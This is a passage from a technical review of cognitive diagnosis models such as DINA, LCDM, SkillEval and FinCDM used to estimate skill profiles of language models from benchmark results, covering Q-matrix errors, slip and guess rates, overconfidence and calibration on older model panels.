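Skill-wise accuracy fell less, from 0.959 to 0.879 for maximum likelihood with 20 items. A profile of four or five skills is wrong if any one skill is wrong, so small losses in accuracy on each skill add up. With poor items, Q-matrix errors did little further harm because most profiles were already wrong.

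Rupp and Templin (2008), in *The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy*, had earlier examined how particular Q-matrix errors affect the results. They simulated a test of four skills with every possible combination of required skills, then altered the Q-matrix to remove some of those combinations. Leaving out a skill that an item needed inflated that item's slip estimate, while adding a skill that it didn't need inflated its guess estimate. Respondents whose profiles contained the missing combinations were often misclassified.

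A missing Q-matrix entry harms a profile because failures can count against the wrong skill. Suppose an item needs algebra and geometry but the Q-matrix lists only algebra. An AI model that has algebra but lacks geometry will probably fail the item. If the slip and guess rates are set at 0.1, that failure divides the model's estimated odds of having algebra by nine.

Estimated slip rates can limit this damage. Many supposed masters fail the mislabelled item, so its slip estimate rises. If slip reaches 0.5 and guess stays at 0.1, a failure divides the odds of mastery by only 1.8. The nonparametric method counts mismatches without this correction, which may be why it did so much worse than maximum likelihood with 40 items and 20% errors (0.629 against 0.779). Slip and guess estimates can therefore help protect the profiles from labelling mistakes even when they are too imprecise to report for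 individual items.

More flexible models also classified profiles more accurately when the Q-matrix was wrong. With 40 good items and 20% errors, the log-linear model (LCDM) classified 0.860 of profiles correctly by maximum likelihood, compared with 0.779 for DINA. Oka and Okada generated each model's data from that same model, so this isn't a direct comparison. A plausible reason for the difference is that under DINA, lacking one of an item's listed skills has the same effect as lacking them all, so a skill listed by mistake can cancel the evidence for the others. The LCDM can estimate that the mistaken skill contributes close to zero.

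Oka and Okada recommend comparing the fit of several Q-matrices. With a few dozen AI models, differences in fit will often be too small to choose between them, so an evaluator should also check whether the profiles change between plausible Q-matrices. If a skill's classification depends on a disputed label, the evaluation needs more items that clearly require that skill.

### Few items per skill

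Sen and Cohen also found that with 24 or 36 items, whole-profile accuracy changed only slightly between 50 and 5,000 respondents. With 12 items, it improved up to about 200 respondents and then levelled off. Across all conditions, DINA's accuracy averaged 63% and ranged from 47% to 80%. The lowest values came from 12-item tests of five skills, where three of the skills had only three items each.

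These figures are suspiciously low for the longer tests. The 36-item test of three skills had six single-skill items for each skill, with a slip rate of 0.13 and a guess rate of 0.25. If we know those rates and half the respondents have each skill, the single-skill items alone, which are half the test, should classify about 90% of profiles correctly. Sen and Cohen never reached more than 80%, even with 5,000 respondents. They also report higher accuracy with 12 items than with 24 or 36, although more items should raise accuracy. Something in the fitting or scoring may have lowered the results, so they are better evidence about the effect of sample size than about how accurate DINA can be.

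*The accuracy and consistency of mastery for each content domain* (Seo and Kim, 2021) isolates the effect of having few items, because it simulated 1,000 respondents. It compared DINA with the Rasch model, an item response model in which items differ only in difficulty and each respondent has a continuous ability. The simulation generated answers from continuous abilities in four subjects rather than from DINA, and each item tested one subject. A respondent counted as a true master of a subject if their ability in it was above average.

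| Items per skill | Rasch, unrelated skills | DINA, unrelated skills | Rasch, correlation 0.7 | DINA, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.738 |
| 10 | 0.785 | 0.764 | 0.786 | 0.789 |
| 15 | 0.813 | 0.795 | 0.814 | 0.820 |
| 20 | 0.850 | 0.819 | 0.827 | 0.832 |

These are skill-wise accuracies, so a coin flip would score 0.5. Five items per skill gave about 0.73 under either model. The true abilities were continuous, and respondents just above and just below the cut-off are hard to tell apart. Many items were also too easy or too hard to separate them.

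DINA's mastery decisions were slightly more accurate than those from a separate Rasch scale for each skill when the skills were correlated, and slightly less accurate when they weren't. Its lead on five-item subjects was never more than about one percentage point. An evaluator whose tasks each need one skill could therefore use the Rasch scales and get equally accurate decisions. DINA is better suited to tasks that combine skills, which this comparison didn't include.

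DINA and Rasch can be similarly accurate in a simulation and still disagree on a real test. On a Korean medical licensing examination with 3,265 candidates and 360 items, they gave the same mastery decision in only 54% to 63% of cases, depending on the subject. Seo and Kim set the Rasch cut-off themselves, at an ability of zero, while DINA divides candidates wherever two groups fit the answers best. The models may have disagreed only because they put the line between masters and non-masters in different places. Nobody knew the candidates' true mastery, so the disagreement doesn't show which model was right.

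### Overconfident mastery probabilities

Kreitchmann and colleagues measured false confidence in 15-item tests, but they note that the most probable profile can remain the same even when its estimated probability is too high.

Longer tests reduce the problem for DINA but do not remove it when the items are poor. The table shows their results for 30 items and 100 respondents, before and after they averaged the profile probabilities over resampled panels.

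| Model | True slip and guess rates | True whole-profile accuracy | Accuracy according to EM | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINA | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| DINA | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| DINA | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| G-DINA | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| G-DINA | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| G-DINA | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.28 |

For G-DINA, the uncorrected figure was above 0.9 whether the true accuracy was 0.85 or 0.20, so an evaluator couldn't use it to tell a good suite from a useless one. The corrected figures ranked the suites correctly, but they were somewhat too low for good items and too high for poor ones.

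A small example shows why averaging helps. Suppose an AI model has passed two algebra items with slip and guess rates of 0.1, so its odds of mastery are 81 to 1. It then fails a third item with a guess rate of 0.1. The probability of mastery drops to 1% if that item's slip rate is 0.0001, but only to 95% if the slip rate is 0.2. When the panel's answers leave both slip rates equally plausible, the average probability is 48%, so the evaluator should treat the skill as undecided. A program that uses only the estimate of 0.0001 would report non-mastery with 99% certainty.

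The correction matters less with larger samples. For DINA with 30 items and 1,000 respondents, the uncorrected figure was within 0.02 of the true value when the rates were 0.1 or 0.2, and 0.06 too high when they were 0.3.

Methods that don't estimate slip and guess for each item can also overstate how reliable their classifications are. *Variable-Length Cognitive Diagnostic Computerized Adaptive Testing in Small-Scale Assessments* examines adaptive tests, which choose each new item based on previous answers and can stop once the classification seems certain enough. Its calibration-free methods classified respondents satisfactorily but overestimated reliability when the items were poor. In an adaptive evaluation, that error could end the test before the AI model has answered enough items for a reliable classification.

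## Skill profiles fitted to thousands of language models

The main obstacle to estimating slip and guess is a shortage of masters, which a panel of several thousand AI models removes. Liu and colleagues fitted DINA to such a panel of language models in 2026. Their data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and covered MATH Level 5, a set of Olympiad-style mathematics problems. They started with 4,491 models and 1,324 problems, and kept 2,765 models and 903 problems after dropping those with pass rates below 5%.

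### A Q-matrix built from text

Nobody had labelled the problems by skill, so Liu and colleagues built a first Q-matrix from the text:

1. An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, converted each problem and its worked solution into a long list of numbers. Similar texts get similar lists.
2. They compressed each list to 20 numbers and grouped problems whose lists were close together, with a penalty for mixing MATH's seven official question types. This produced 28 groups of at least ten problems each.
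3. A language model, Gemini-3-Pro, described the skill that each group seemed to need, and they checked its description against the group's most distinctive keywords.

Each group became one skill, such as "Vector Operations" or "Circles and Angles". In this reference Q-matrix, every problem requires exactly one skill.

The reference is only a starting point, because the fit can add and remove skills. Liu and colleagues gave each entry of the Q-matrix a prior probability of 0.9 of agreeing with the reference. This is a loose constraint, because a problem has 28 entries and the prior probability that all of them agree is only 5%. The reference lists one skill per problem, but each of the other 27 entries has a 10% chance of becoming a one, so under the prior the average problem requires 3.6 skills.

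### Estimating everything at once

The EM algorithm would be hopeless here. With 28 skills there are 268 million possible profiles, so each round would need about 742 billion profile probabilities for the 2,765 models. Liu and colleagues used joint estimation instead, with the Q-matrix as a further unknown. Their algorithm is a form of stochastic approximation EM, and each round has four steps:

1. For each AI model and each skill, compare how probable the model's answers are with the skill and without it, holding its other skills fixed. Then mark the skill as mastered or not at random, with the probability that this comparison gives.
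2. Do the same for each entry of the Q-matrix, using all the models' answers to that problem and adding the prior.
3. Count the masters of each problem and their passes, and likewise for non-masters. Blend these counts into a running average, giving each new round less weight than the one before.
4. Divide passes by masters to get c, the masters' pass rate, and do the same for non-masters to get the guess rate g. The slip rate is 1 − c.

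In symbols, steps 1 and 3 are

```
log-odds that model i has skill k
    = Σ_j [ log P(x_ij | skill k mastered) − log P(x_ij | skill k not mastered) ]

count_new = (1 − γ) × count_old + γ × count_this_round
```

where γ shrinks from round to round, so that the randomness of the draws gradually averages out. Only problems that require skill k contribute to the sum. One round takes about 103,000 random draws, one for each model and skill and one for each problem and skill. A simulated dataset with 3,000 respondents, 2,000 items and 30 skills took about seven minutes.

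This algorithm is fast, but unlike Gibbs sampling, it doesn't estimate how uncertain the slip and guess rates are. Step 4 can also produce boundary estimates, as EM can.

### Good skill decisions, wrong profiles

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated DINA data with 500 to 3,000 respondents, 1,000 or 2,000 items and 15 or 30 skills. Half the items required one skill, a quarter required two and a quarter required three. The table gives results from the runs that used the same 0.9 prior as the real fit.

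| Skills | Items | True slip and guess | Skill-wise accuracy, N = 3,000 | Whole-profile accuracy, N = 500 | Whole-profile accuracy, N = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.997 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.982 | 0.581 | 0.610 |
| 30 | 2,000 | 0.3 | 0.998 | 0.933 | 0.940 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The second row is closest to the MATH data. Individual decisions were right 98% of the time, but about four in ten profiles contained at least one mistake. This is roughly the rate expected if mistakes were independent, since 0.982 to the 30th power is 0.58. Doubling the number of items raised whole-profile accuracy by 33 points, while increasing the number of respondents sixfold raised it by only three.

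Errors in the slip and guess estimates were small throughout. Adding respondents reduced them further and also improved the Q-matrix. With 30 skills, 1,000 items and the 0.9 prior, the algorithm got every skill right for 96.6% of the items when there were 500 respondents and for all of them when there were 3,000.

These simulations were easier than the real data in two ways. Each of the 30 skills had about 58 items, including 17 that required no other skill, while some of the MATH skills started with only ten problems. The simulated reference Q-matrix was also mostly correct, because Liu and colleagues made it by replacing a tenth of the true entries with random 0s and 1s, which left about 5% of all entries wrong. The MATH reference lists one skill per problem, so if many problems need two or three, it systematically omits skills, and the simulations did not test that kind of error.

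### Masters who fail half the time

On the MATH problems, masters passed 53% of the time on average and non-masters 15%. The mean slip rate was therefore 0.47, and the mean discrimination was 0.38.

The paper defines slip as 1 − c but later calls c the slipping parameter and gives its average as 0.53, so the slip rate is easy to misread. It also reports a correlation of −0.88 between the slipping parameters and the problems' pass rates. A negative correlation makes sense for 1 − c, because models that have mastered the required skills slip more on harder problems, but not for c. Whether 0.53 is the average of c or of 1 − c, the average slip rate is close to one half.

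Sampling error doesn't explain such a high slip rate. The overall pass rate was 0.26, which implies that about 29% of the models, or 800, counted as masters of a typical problem. If we knew which models these were, the standard error of the slip rate would be about 0.02. The true uncertainty is larger, partly because many of the models are variants of a few base models, but it isn't large enough for a small true slip rate to produce an estimate of 0.47. The filter also removed 421 problems, many of which almost no model could solve, so masters would probably slip even more often on the full benchmark.

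Slip seems to reflect problem difficulty. Two problems can both require "Vector Operations" when one is much harder than the other. DINA has no separate difficulty parameter, so the harder problem gets a higher slip rate. The correlation of −0.88 fits this explanation, though part of it is automatic because results from models that have the required skills count toward both the slip rate and the pass rate. A precise slip estimate from a large panel therefore doesn't show what causes the slips.

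At these average rates, a pass multiplies the odds of mastery by 3.5 and a failure divides them by 1.8. An item with slip and guess rates of 0.3 provides about as much evidence, so the second row of the simulation table is the best guide to the real profiles.

### How the answers changed the Q-matrix

Liu and colleagues annotated 45 of the 903 problems to show how the fit had revised the reference labels. The fit kept some labels, replaced others, and in a third group added a skill that the text-based grouping had missed. One problem in the third group was to find the smallest distance between the origin and a parabola. Its reference label was "Range of Functions", and the fit added "Solve Equations", which is reasonable because the solution ends with solving an equation.

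Some of the added skill labels make no sense. "Game Theory with Integers" was added to "What is the sum of all the odd integers between 500 and 700?", and "Congruence and Modular" was added to a problem about square roots. The paper's appendix calls these labels noise. The 45 problems were chosen to cover all 28 skills, so we can't use them to estimate how common such labels are in the other 858.

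The prior does little to prevent this. It favors leaving a skill out by nine to one, but at the average rates, four failures by AI models that have the problem's other skills but lack the new one are enough to outweigh it, and the panel has 2,765 models. A skill's name also comes from the group of problems it started with, so if the fit attaches the skill to many others, the name may no longer describe what its problems have in common.

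### Average mastery and plain accuracy

To check the profiles, Liu and colleagues averaged each AI model's mastery over the 28 skills and found a rank correlation of 0.96 between this average and the model's plain accuracy. They take this as support for the mastery estimates, and it rules out a gross failure, since a model that solves more problems should have more skills.

The correlation of 0.96 between average mastery and accuracy doesn't show whether the profiles add anything to the score, because we would expect it from both very informative profiles and useless ones. Suppose half the AI models have mastered only algebra and half only geometry, and all have the same score. Perfect profiles would separate the two groups completely, but every model would have the same average mastery. If the 28 mastery values were instead just noisy copies of the overall score, their average would also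 correlate almost perfectly with accuracy.

The differences between model families are better evidence. Models based on DeepSeek had an average mastery of 0.58 on "Common Divisors or Multiples", above the panel's average of 0.50, but only 0.20 on "Vector Operations", where the panel averaged 0.47. A single score could not show that reversal. Qwen models had between about 0.55 and 0.75 on nearly every skill, so a single score describes them fairly well.

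Family averages can be misleading, though. LLaMA-2 models scored higher than the newer LLaMA-3 models, with a mean accuracy of 0.285 against 0.121 for LLaMA-3 itself. A likely reason is the filter that dropped models scoring below 5%. If it removed most LLaMA-2 models, the remaining ones would be unusually good.

### The consistency theorem and its missing profiles

With a fixed number of items, joint estimates can stay wrong no matter how many respondents there are. *A Joint MLE Approach to Large-Scale Structured Latent Attribute Analysis* (Gu and Xu, 2020) proved that this error disappears as the numbers of respondents and items both grow, even if the number of skills also grows slowly. Liu and colleagues rely on this theorem to justify their method.

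The theorem says that two error shares become negligible compared with these bounds:

```
share of items with a wrong Q-matrix row:      γ / (β × p)
share of respondents with a wrong profile:     γ / (β × δ)

γ = (log J)^(1+ε) × sqrt( M × log(2^K) ) / sqrt(J)
```

Here M is the average pass rate and ε is a small positive number. β is the smallest squared gap between masters' and non-masters' pass rates on any item. For each skill, at least a share δ of the items must require only that skill. Each of the 2^K profiles must describe at least a share p of the respondents.

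The condition on p fails badly in the MATH data. Even if all 2,765 models had different profiles, they would cover only 0.001% of the 268 million possible profiles. That many models could cover every profile only if there were 11 skills or fewer.

The revised Q-matrix is affected most, since p appears in its bound. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the skills added to a problem are needed. The bound for profiles doesn't contain p, so missing profiles may matter less there, but the theorem assumes the condition for both results. The profile bound is also too loose to be useful at this size. With 903 items, 28 skills, a pass rate of 0.26, the average gap of 0.38 and the most favorable possible δ, it is about 99, but the share it limits can't exceed 1 anyway. Slip and guess have no separate guarantee. They are pass rates within groups, so they are right only if the Q-matrix and the profiles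 put the right models in each group.

There are two smaller gaps. Liu and colleagues note that their estimator matches the one in the theorem when the prior agreement is 0.5, but they used 0.9 for the real data. The theorem also describes the values that maximise the likelihood, which the algorithm may not find.

The simulations are more reassuring than the theorem because they also violated its condition, with 30 skills and at most 3,000 respondents, and still recovered the Q-matrix almost perfectly. The condition is sufficient for consistency but evidently not always necessary. However, the simulations cover only data generated by DINA.

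Gu and Xu's own simulations, which used slip and guess rates of 0.2, are closer in size to an ordinary evaluation. With 1,000 respondents, 100 items and ten skills, their algorithm got 96.5% of the Q-matrix rows and 95% of the decisions about individual skills right, but only 68% of the complete skill profiles. Although 1,000 respondents were enough to learn the Q-matrix, the algorithm would need more than 100 items to classify all ten skills reliably.

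They also show that joint estimation can fail badly. With 1,000 respondents, 1,000 items and seven skills, the algorithm recovered every profile perfectly in 188 of 200 runs. The reported averages imply that in the other 12, skill decisions were right only about half the time, no better than chance. An evaluator who runs the algorithm once can't tell whether that run failed, so it makes sense to repeat the fit from several starting points, as with EM.

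### SkillEval's test on unseen answers

A profile adds information if it predicts how an AI model will do on new items better than the overall score does. Arda and colleagues tested this with SkillEval, their neural network, on items from five benchmarks. These covered mathematics (MATH), varied reasoning tasks (BBH), graduate-level science (GPQA), reasoning about stories (MuSR) and following precise instructions (IFEval). Their model computes the chance that AI model i passes item j as

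```
P(pass) = sigmoid( f( α_j × (θ_i − d_j) ⊙ q_j ) )
```

θ_i holds the AI model's mastery of each of the 100 skills, graded from 0 to 1, and d_j the item's difficulty on each skill. The number α_j is the item's discrimination, and multiplying by the Q-matrix row q_j removes the skills that the item doesn't need. The function f is a small neural network whose weights can't be negative, so more mastery never lowers the predicted chance of passing. A further step predicts each item's difficulty and discrimination from its text.

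This model has no slip or guess parameters, so we can use its results to judge whether skill profiles of language models are informative, but not how well slip and guess can be estimated from a panel.

Two held-out items show roughly how well DINA would fit the same data. A BBH item about people trading books requires tracking events and tracking objects. Models with both skills passed it 74% of the time, models with one skill 33% or 22%, and models with neither 10%. DINA would fit this item fairly well, with a slip rate of 0.26. On an IFEval item labelled with word-count constraints and Urdu dialogue, models with only the word-count skill passed 97% of the time, slightly more often than models with both skills. DINA would classify the models with only the word-count skill as non-masters, so its estimated guess rate would be very high.

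### Agreement between training runs

Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval five times from different random starting values. For a given skill, the mastery estimates from two runs correlated at 0.96 on average. For IRTNet, a neural model whose dimensions have no assigned meaning, the correlation was about zero, and it rose to only 0.10 to 0.43 after the best possible rotation of one run onto another. The difference arises because SkillEval's fixed Q-matrix ties each dimension to the same items in every run.

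All five runs used the same AI models, items and Q-matrix, so the 0.96 measures how consistently the training procedure reaches the same estimates, not how much those estimates would change with other data. If a skill has six items, an AI model's pass rate on them has a standard error of up to 0.20, and six different items could easily give a different pass rate. Retraining on the same six answers would not show this variation.

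This matters most for the many skills with fewer than ten items. At the other extreme, a skill about nested true and false statements had 1,880. In a later experiment that used four fifths of the items, only half the skills had 20 or more items.

That experiment also comes closest to testing stability with different items. Arda and colleagues estimated the profiles of 200 AI models from 500 randomly chosen answers each, about seven per skill, and compared them with profiles from all 7,618 available answers. The correlation between the two sets of profiles averaged 0.57 across skills. The 500 answers were among the 7,618, so profiles from two separate sets of 500 would probably agree less.

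To measure stability directly, an evaluator could divide each skill's items into two halves, estimate mastery from each half and correlate the two sets of estimates. Dividing the panel of AI models in the same way would test how much the item parameters depend on which models it includes.

### How much the skills add

For each AI model, Arda and colleagues correlated mastery of each skill with accuracy on held-out items testing that skill. The correlation averaged 0.73 across models. But some skills are easier than others for nearly every model, so the correlation could be high even if every model had the same profile, high on the easy skills and low on the hard ones.

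A stricter test in their appendix compares AI models with one another on each skill, to check whether those with higher mastery do better on that skill's held-out items than their other results would predict. The test covers the 41 skills with at least ten held-out items. As a placebo, they shuffled the skill labels of the held-out items within each benchmark.

| Other results taken into account | Correlation that remains | With shuffled labels |
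|---|---|---|
| None (computed within each AI model, all skills) | 0.73 | not reported |
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | not reported |

The skill profiles contain information beyond the overall score. But much of the 0.35 remained when the labels were wrong, so it came largely from differences between benchmarks rather than from the particular skills. Mastery explained about 2% of the variation left after accounting for accuracy on each benchmark, and almost none of what was left after accounting for accuracy on each of the 38 subtasks.

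An evaluator with these five benchmarks could therefore get nearly all the same information from a table of subtask scores, without a Q-matrix or statistical model. Part of the overlap arises because Arda and colleagues gave each item's benchmark and subtask to the language model that named the skills. Skills that cut across subtasks might add more information.

A comparison on new answers to familiar items supports the same conclusion. A standard item response model, with one ability number per AI model, predicted these answers better than SkillEval did with its 100 mastery values. Given one passed and one failed answer, it assigned the passed one the higher probability 86% of the time, compared with 82% for SkillEval. The item response model had some advantage because it learned each item's difficulty from the answers, while SkillEval had to infer it from the text.

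Profiles did better at choosing which AI model should answer a question. Always using the strongest model answered 61.6% of held-out items correctly. Choosing the model predicted to be most likely to answer each item correctly raised this to 65.7%, while a simple method that looked up similar questions reached 62.1%. The models differ enough for choosing between them to improve accuracy, even if subtask scores would reveal most of those differences.

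### Profiling a new model from a few answers

With calibration, an evaluator who has only one new AI model can use estimates from a large panel of models. In DINA, the evaluator would take the slip rates, guess rates and profile shares from the panel and use the new model's answers only to determine its profile.

Adaptive testing gets more information from those answers by choosing each question based on the previous ones. Suppose every item has slip and guess rates of 0.1. If the probability that an AI model has mastered algebra is 50%, passing one more algebra item raises it to 90% and failing lowers it to 10%. If the probability is already 99%, a pass raises it to 99.9% and a failure lowers it to 92%. The model would be classified as having mastered algebra either way, so the next question should test another skill.

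Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval on a panel of 3,048 AI models, then froze the item parameters and profiled 200 other models. They assumed that each new model had a typical profile for the panel until it answered its first item. They also used the panel's correlations between skills, so an answer about one skill shifted the estimates of related skills. The adaptive version picked items whose outcome was hardest to predict, with a preference for items that required several skills. The table shows the average error in predicted benchmark scores and how well each skill's estimates agreed with those from all 7,618 answers.

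| Answers | Score error, random items | Score error, adaptive items | Skill agreement, random items | Skill agreement, adaptive items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Twenty adaptive answers predicted benchmark scores as well as 100 random ones, and far better than counting correct answers. Counting had an error of 0.217 after 20 random items because each benchmark had only a few of them. But for the skills themselves, 20 adaptive answers gave an agreement of only 0.42, slightly worse than 100 random answers. Twenty answers spread over 100 skills give little information about most of them, however well one chooses the questions.

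Adaptive testing also needs a large pool of calibrated items to choose from, but an evaluator with a suite of 20 tasks will normally run all of them.

Evaluators also cannot count on borrowing item parameters for a new kind of task. When Arda and colleagues left MuSR and IFEval out of the training data and predicted item difficulty from the text alone, SkillEval's predictions for the two benchmarks together were no better than chance. On IFEval, choosing models by their predicted success gave 41% correct answers, while choosing at random gave 44%. Fifteen of the skills had no training items in this experiment, which explains some of the failure.

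### When the panel is older and weaker

The 200 new models came from the same collection as the panel, but evaluators more often want to profile a model that is newer and stronger than any in it.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how this affects predictions of benchmark scores. They tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, giving each method 50 answers from the new model and the full results of a panel of other models. In one setting, they split the models at random into the panel and the new models. In the other, the panel was the weakest half and the new models were the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

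| Method | New models similar to the panel | New models stronger than the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random answers | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Item response model (P-IRT) | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Item response model combined with a weighted average (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Regression on 50 random answers | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Panel's predictions corrected by the new model's answers (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Of the methods compared, calibrated item response models are the most similar to calibrated DINA. When the new models were stronger, they lost their advantage and did slightly worse than an average that ignored the panel. Regression, the best of the five methods on similar models, became very inaccurate. Only AIPW kept an advantage, because it uses the new model's answers to correct the panel's predictions.

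Later work agrees. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) repeated the experiment with weaker panels, and a plain random sample again beat every structured method except AIPW. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) sorted 84 models by release date and predicted the newest third from older ones. Prediction was easier when the panel included models released shortly before the target. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found large differences in error between historical periods, but predictions from pairwise judging still held up for open-weight models stronger than any in the reference group.

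None of these papers tested DINA, but we can use the MATH fit to work out what would happen. Masters in that fit passed only 53% of the time, so mastery there means doing about as well as the better models in an old panel. At the average slip and guess rates, and starting from even odds, an AI model counts as a master of a skill once it passes more than about 32% of the problems that require only that skill. If a newer model passes five out of ten of these problems, its probability of mastery is 97%. A model that passes nine out of ten would also count as a master. Most strong new models would count as masters of all 28 skills, so the profile would no longer distinguish between them.

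An old panel also has few models with the skills that the hardest tasks require. If 1% of 3,000 models have a skill, only 30 provide evidence about the slip rates of tasks that require it, and even fewer do when a task also requires another rare skill. These slip rates matter most for a frontier model, and a large panel can leave them as uncertain as a small one would.

Before relying on a calibration, an evaluator can check it by estimating the slip and guess rates from the older models in the panel and using those rates to profile the newest ones. If the new models classified as masters pass 90% of items where the calibration predicts 53%, the rates are out of date, and the panel needs recent models or the suite needs harder tasks.

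## Skill profiles from a few dozen models and a few questions per skill

Few evaluations include several thousand AI models, but many report fine-grained scores. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, 363 of 454 entries reported separate scores for parts of the test. Some researchers have also fitted skill profiles to a few dozen models. In *From Scores to Skills*, Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used their method, FinCDM, to profile 30 language models on 70 accounting and finance concepts, with only three questions per concept.

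### Three questions, ten answers each

The concepts come from the syllabus of China's Certified Public Accountant exam and include fixed assets, leases and long-term investment decisions. An undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor of finance wrote the 210 questions and reviewed one another's work. They agreed closely on which concept each question tests, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.937, where 1 is perfect agreement.

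Kuang and colleagues had each AI model answer every question ten times and averaged the results. To get varied responses, they set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 1.2. Their multiple-choice prompt asked for only the letter of the answer.

Asking each question ten times reduces only part of the error. Suppose an AI model can solve 80% of all possible questions on leases and always gives the same answer to the same question. An estimate of its accuracy from three questions has a standard error of 0.23, however many times each question is repeated. If the model instead had a 0.8 chance of being right on every attempt at every question, ten answers to each of the three questions would cut the standard error to 0.07. Real models fall between these two cases.

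Repeated answers can also help estimate item parameters. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that these estimates were more precise when each respondent supplied a probability instead of one right-or-wrong answer. But the error still shrank only with the square root of the number of respondents, and a panel of 30 is small.

### Why Kuang and colleagues didn't use DINA

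Kuang and colleagues argue that DINA and its relatives depend heavily on an accurate Q-matrix and strict assumptions. They also worry that neural models overfit when there are few test-takers and many skills. They chose non-negative matrix co-factorization, which approximates the table of answers X and the Q-matrix at the same time:

```
X ≈ E × U       (210 questions × 30 models)
Q ≈ E × V       (210 questions × 70 concepts)
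F = Uᵀ × V      (30 models × 70 concepts)
```

The tables E, U and V contain no negative numbers and share a set of unnamed hidden skills. E describes how much each question draws on each hidden skill, U how much of each skill each AI model has, and V how strongly each skill relates to each concept. The program makes the squared errors in the first two lines small and penalizes large entries. F is the mastery table. FinCDM has no slip or guess rates, so it can't be used to check how well a small panel estimates them.

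The fit doesn't use F, so the data don't determine its scale. If we double every number in E and halve every number in U and V, the predicted answers and the predicted Q-matrix stay the same, but every mastery value falls to a quarter. Only the penalties in the fit depend on the scale. Kuang and colleagues count a concept as mastered when its "mastery probability" is above 0.9, but the entries of F have no upper limit, and they don't explain how these entries become probabilities. Unless a later step rescales them, the number of mastered concepts depends partly on the penalty settings.

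### Forty concepts at 63% accuracy

The table shows some of the profiles.

| AI model | Accuracy | Concepts mastered, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 0.63 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 39 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro-256k | 0.84 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 33 |
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 25 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.24 | 10 |

Kuang and colleagues argue that the profiles show differences that a single score does not. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao had the same accuracy, but Gemini did better on leases and contingencies, and Doubao did better on investment, financing and working capital. These differences might matter to a bank choosing between the two models.

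Qwen3-0.6B, in the bottom row, did no better than the 0.25 accuracy expected from guessing among four options, yet FinCDM credits it with ten concepts. This is a reason for doubt, because an AI model with a 0.24 chance of answering each question correctly would get all three questions right on only about one concept.

Kuang and colleagues also labelled 101 questions from FinEval, an existing Chinese finance benchmark. The questions covered only 38 of the 70 concepts, and 13 of them were on commercial law. This finding is useful and depends only on the labels. The profiles from those questions are harder to interpret. Doubao-1.5-Pro-256k had an accuracy of 0.85 and mastered six concepts, while DBRX had an accuracy of 0.42 and mastered seven. Kuang and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the uneven coverage, because a few common concepts can dominate the accuracy score.

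Thirty-eight concepts appear in both question sets, so Kuang and colleagues could have tested stability directly by checking whether an AI model that mastered a concept on one set also mastered it on the other. They don't report this comparison.

### The reported accuracy of 0.94

Kuang and colleagues' main statistical evidence is that FinCDM reached an accuracy of 0.94, against 0.71 for a neural cognitive diagnosis model and 0.75 for a graph-based one. They measured accuracy by reconstructing the table of answers and comparing it with the original, which they had already used to fit the model. The 0.94 therefore measures how closely FinCDM can reproduce the answers it was fitted to, which is weak evidence that its skill profiles are meaningful.

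A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful mastery values. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there are 100 hidden skills. We copy the answers into the first 30 columns of E and the Q-matrix into the other 70, then give each AI model and each concept a hidden skill of its own. The reconstruction is perfect, and would be even if the answers were random. But no AI model shares a hidden skill with any concept, so every mastery value in F is zero. The penalties would probably lead the program to a different solution, and Kuang and colleagues don't state how many hidden skills they used.

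A better test would hide a tenth of the answers, fit the DINA model to the rest and predict the hidden ones. This would have been easy because the fitting formula has a weight for each answer, and setting that weight to zero hides the answer. The test should also compare DINA's predictions with simple ones based on the AI model's overall accuracy and the question's pass rate among the other models.

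### The expert check

For a case study, Kuang and colleagues chose two concepts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet hadn't mastered, according to FinCDM. Claude had failed all six questions on them. Five auditing experts then named the concept behind each question without seeing the original labels, and 28 of their 30 answers matched them.

This is good evidence that the labels are right, but it doesn't show whether Claude 3.5 would fail six other questions on the same concepts. Its overall accuracy was 0.74. An AI model with no particular weakness, and so a 0.74 chance of answering each question correctly, would fail all three questions on at least two of the 70 concepts about 35% of the time. Claude 3.5 could therefore have missed every question on two concepts by chance.

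### A profile produced by chance

We can extend this calculation to a whole profile. Imagine an AI model that has the same 0.8 chance of solving every question, whatever the concept, so it has no real strengths or weaknesses. Across 70 concepts with three questions each, we would expect these results:

| Questions right | Probability | Expected number of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 35.8 |
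| 2 | 0.384 | 26.9 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 6.7 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.6 |

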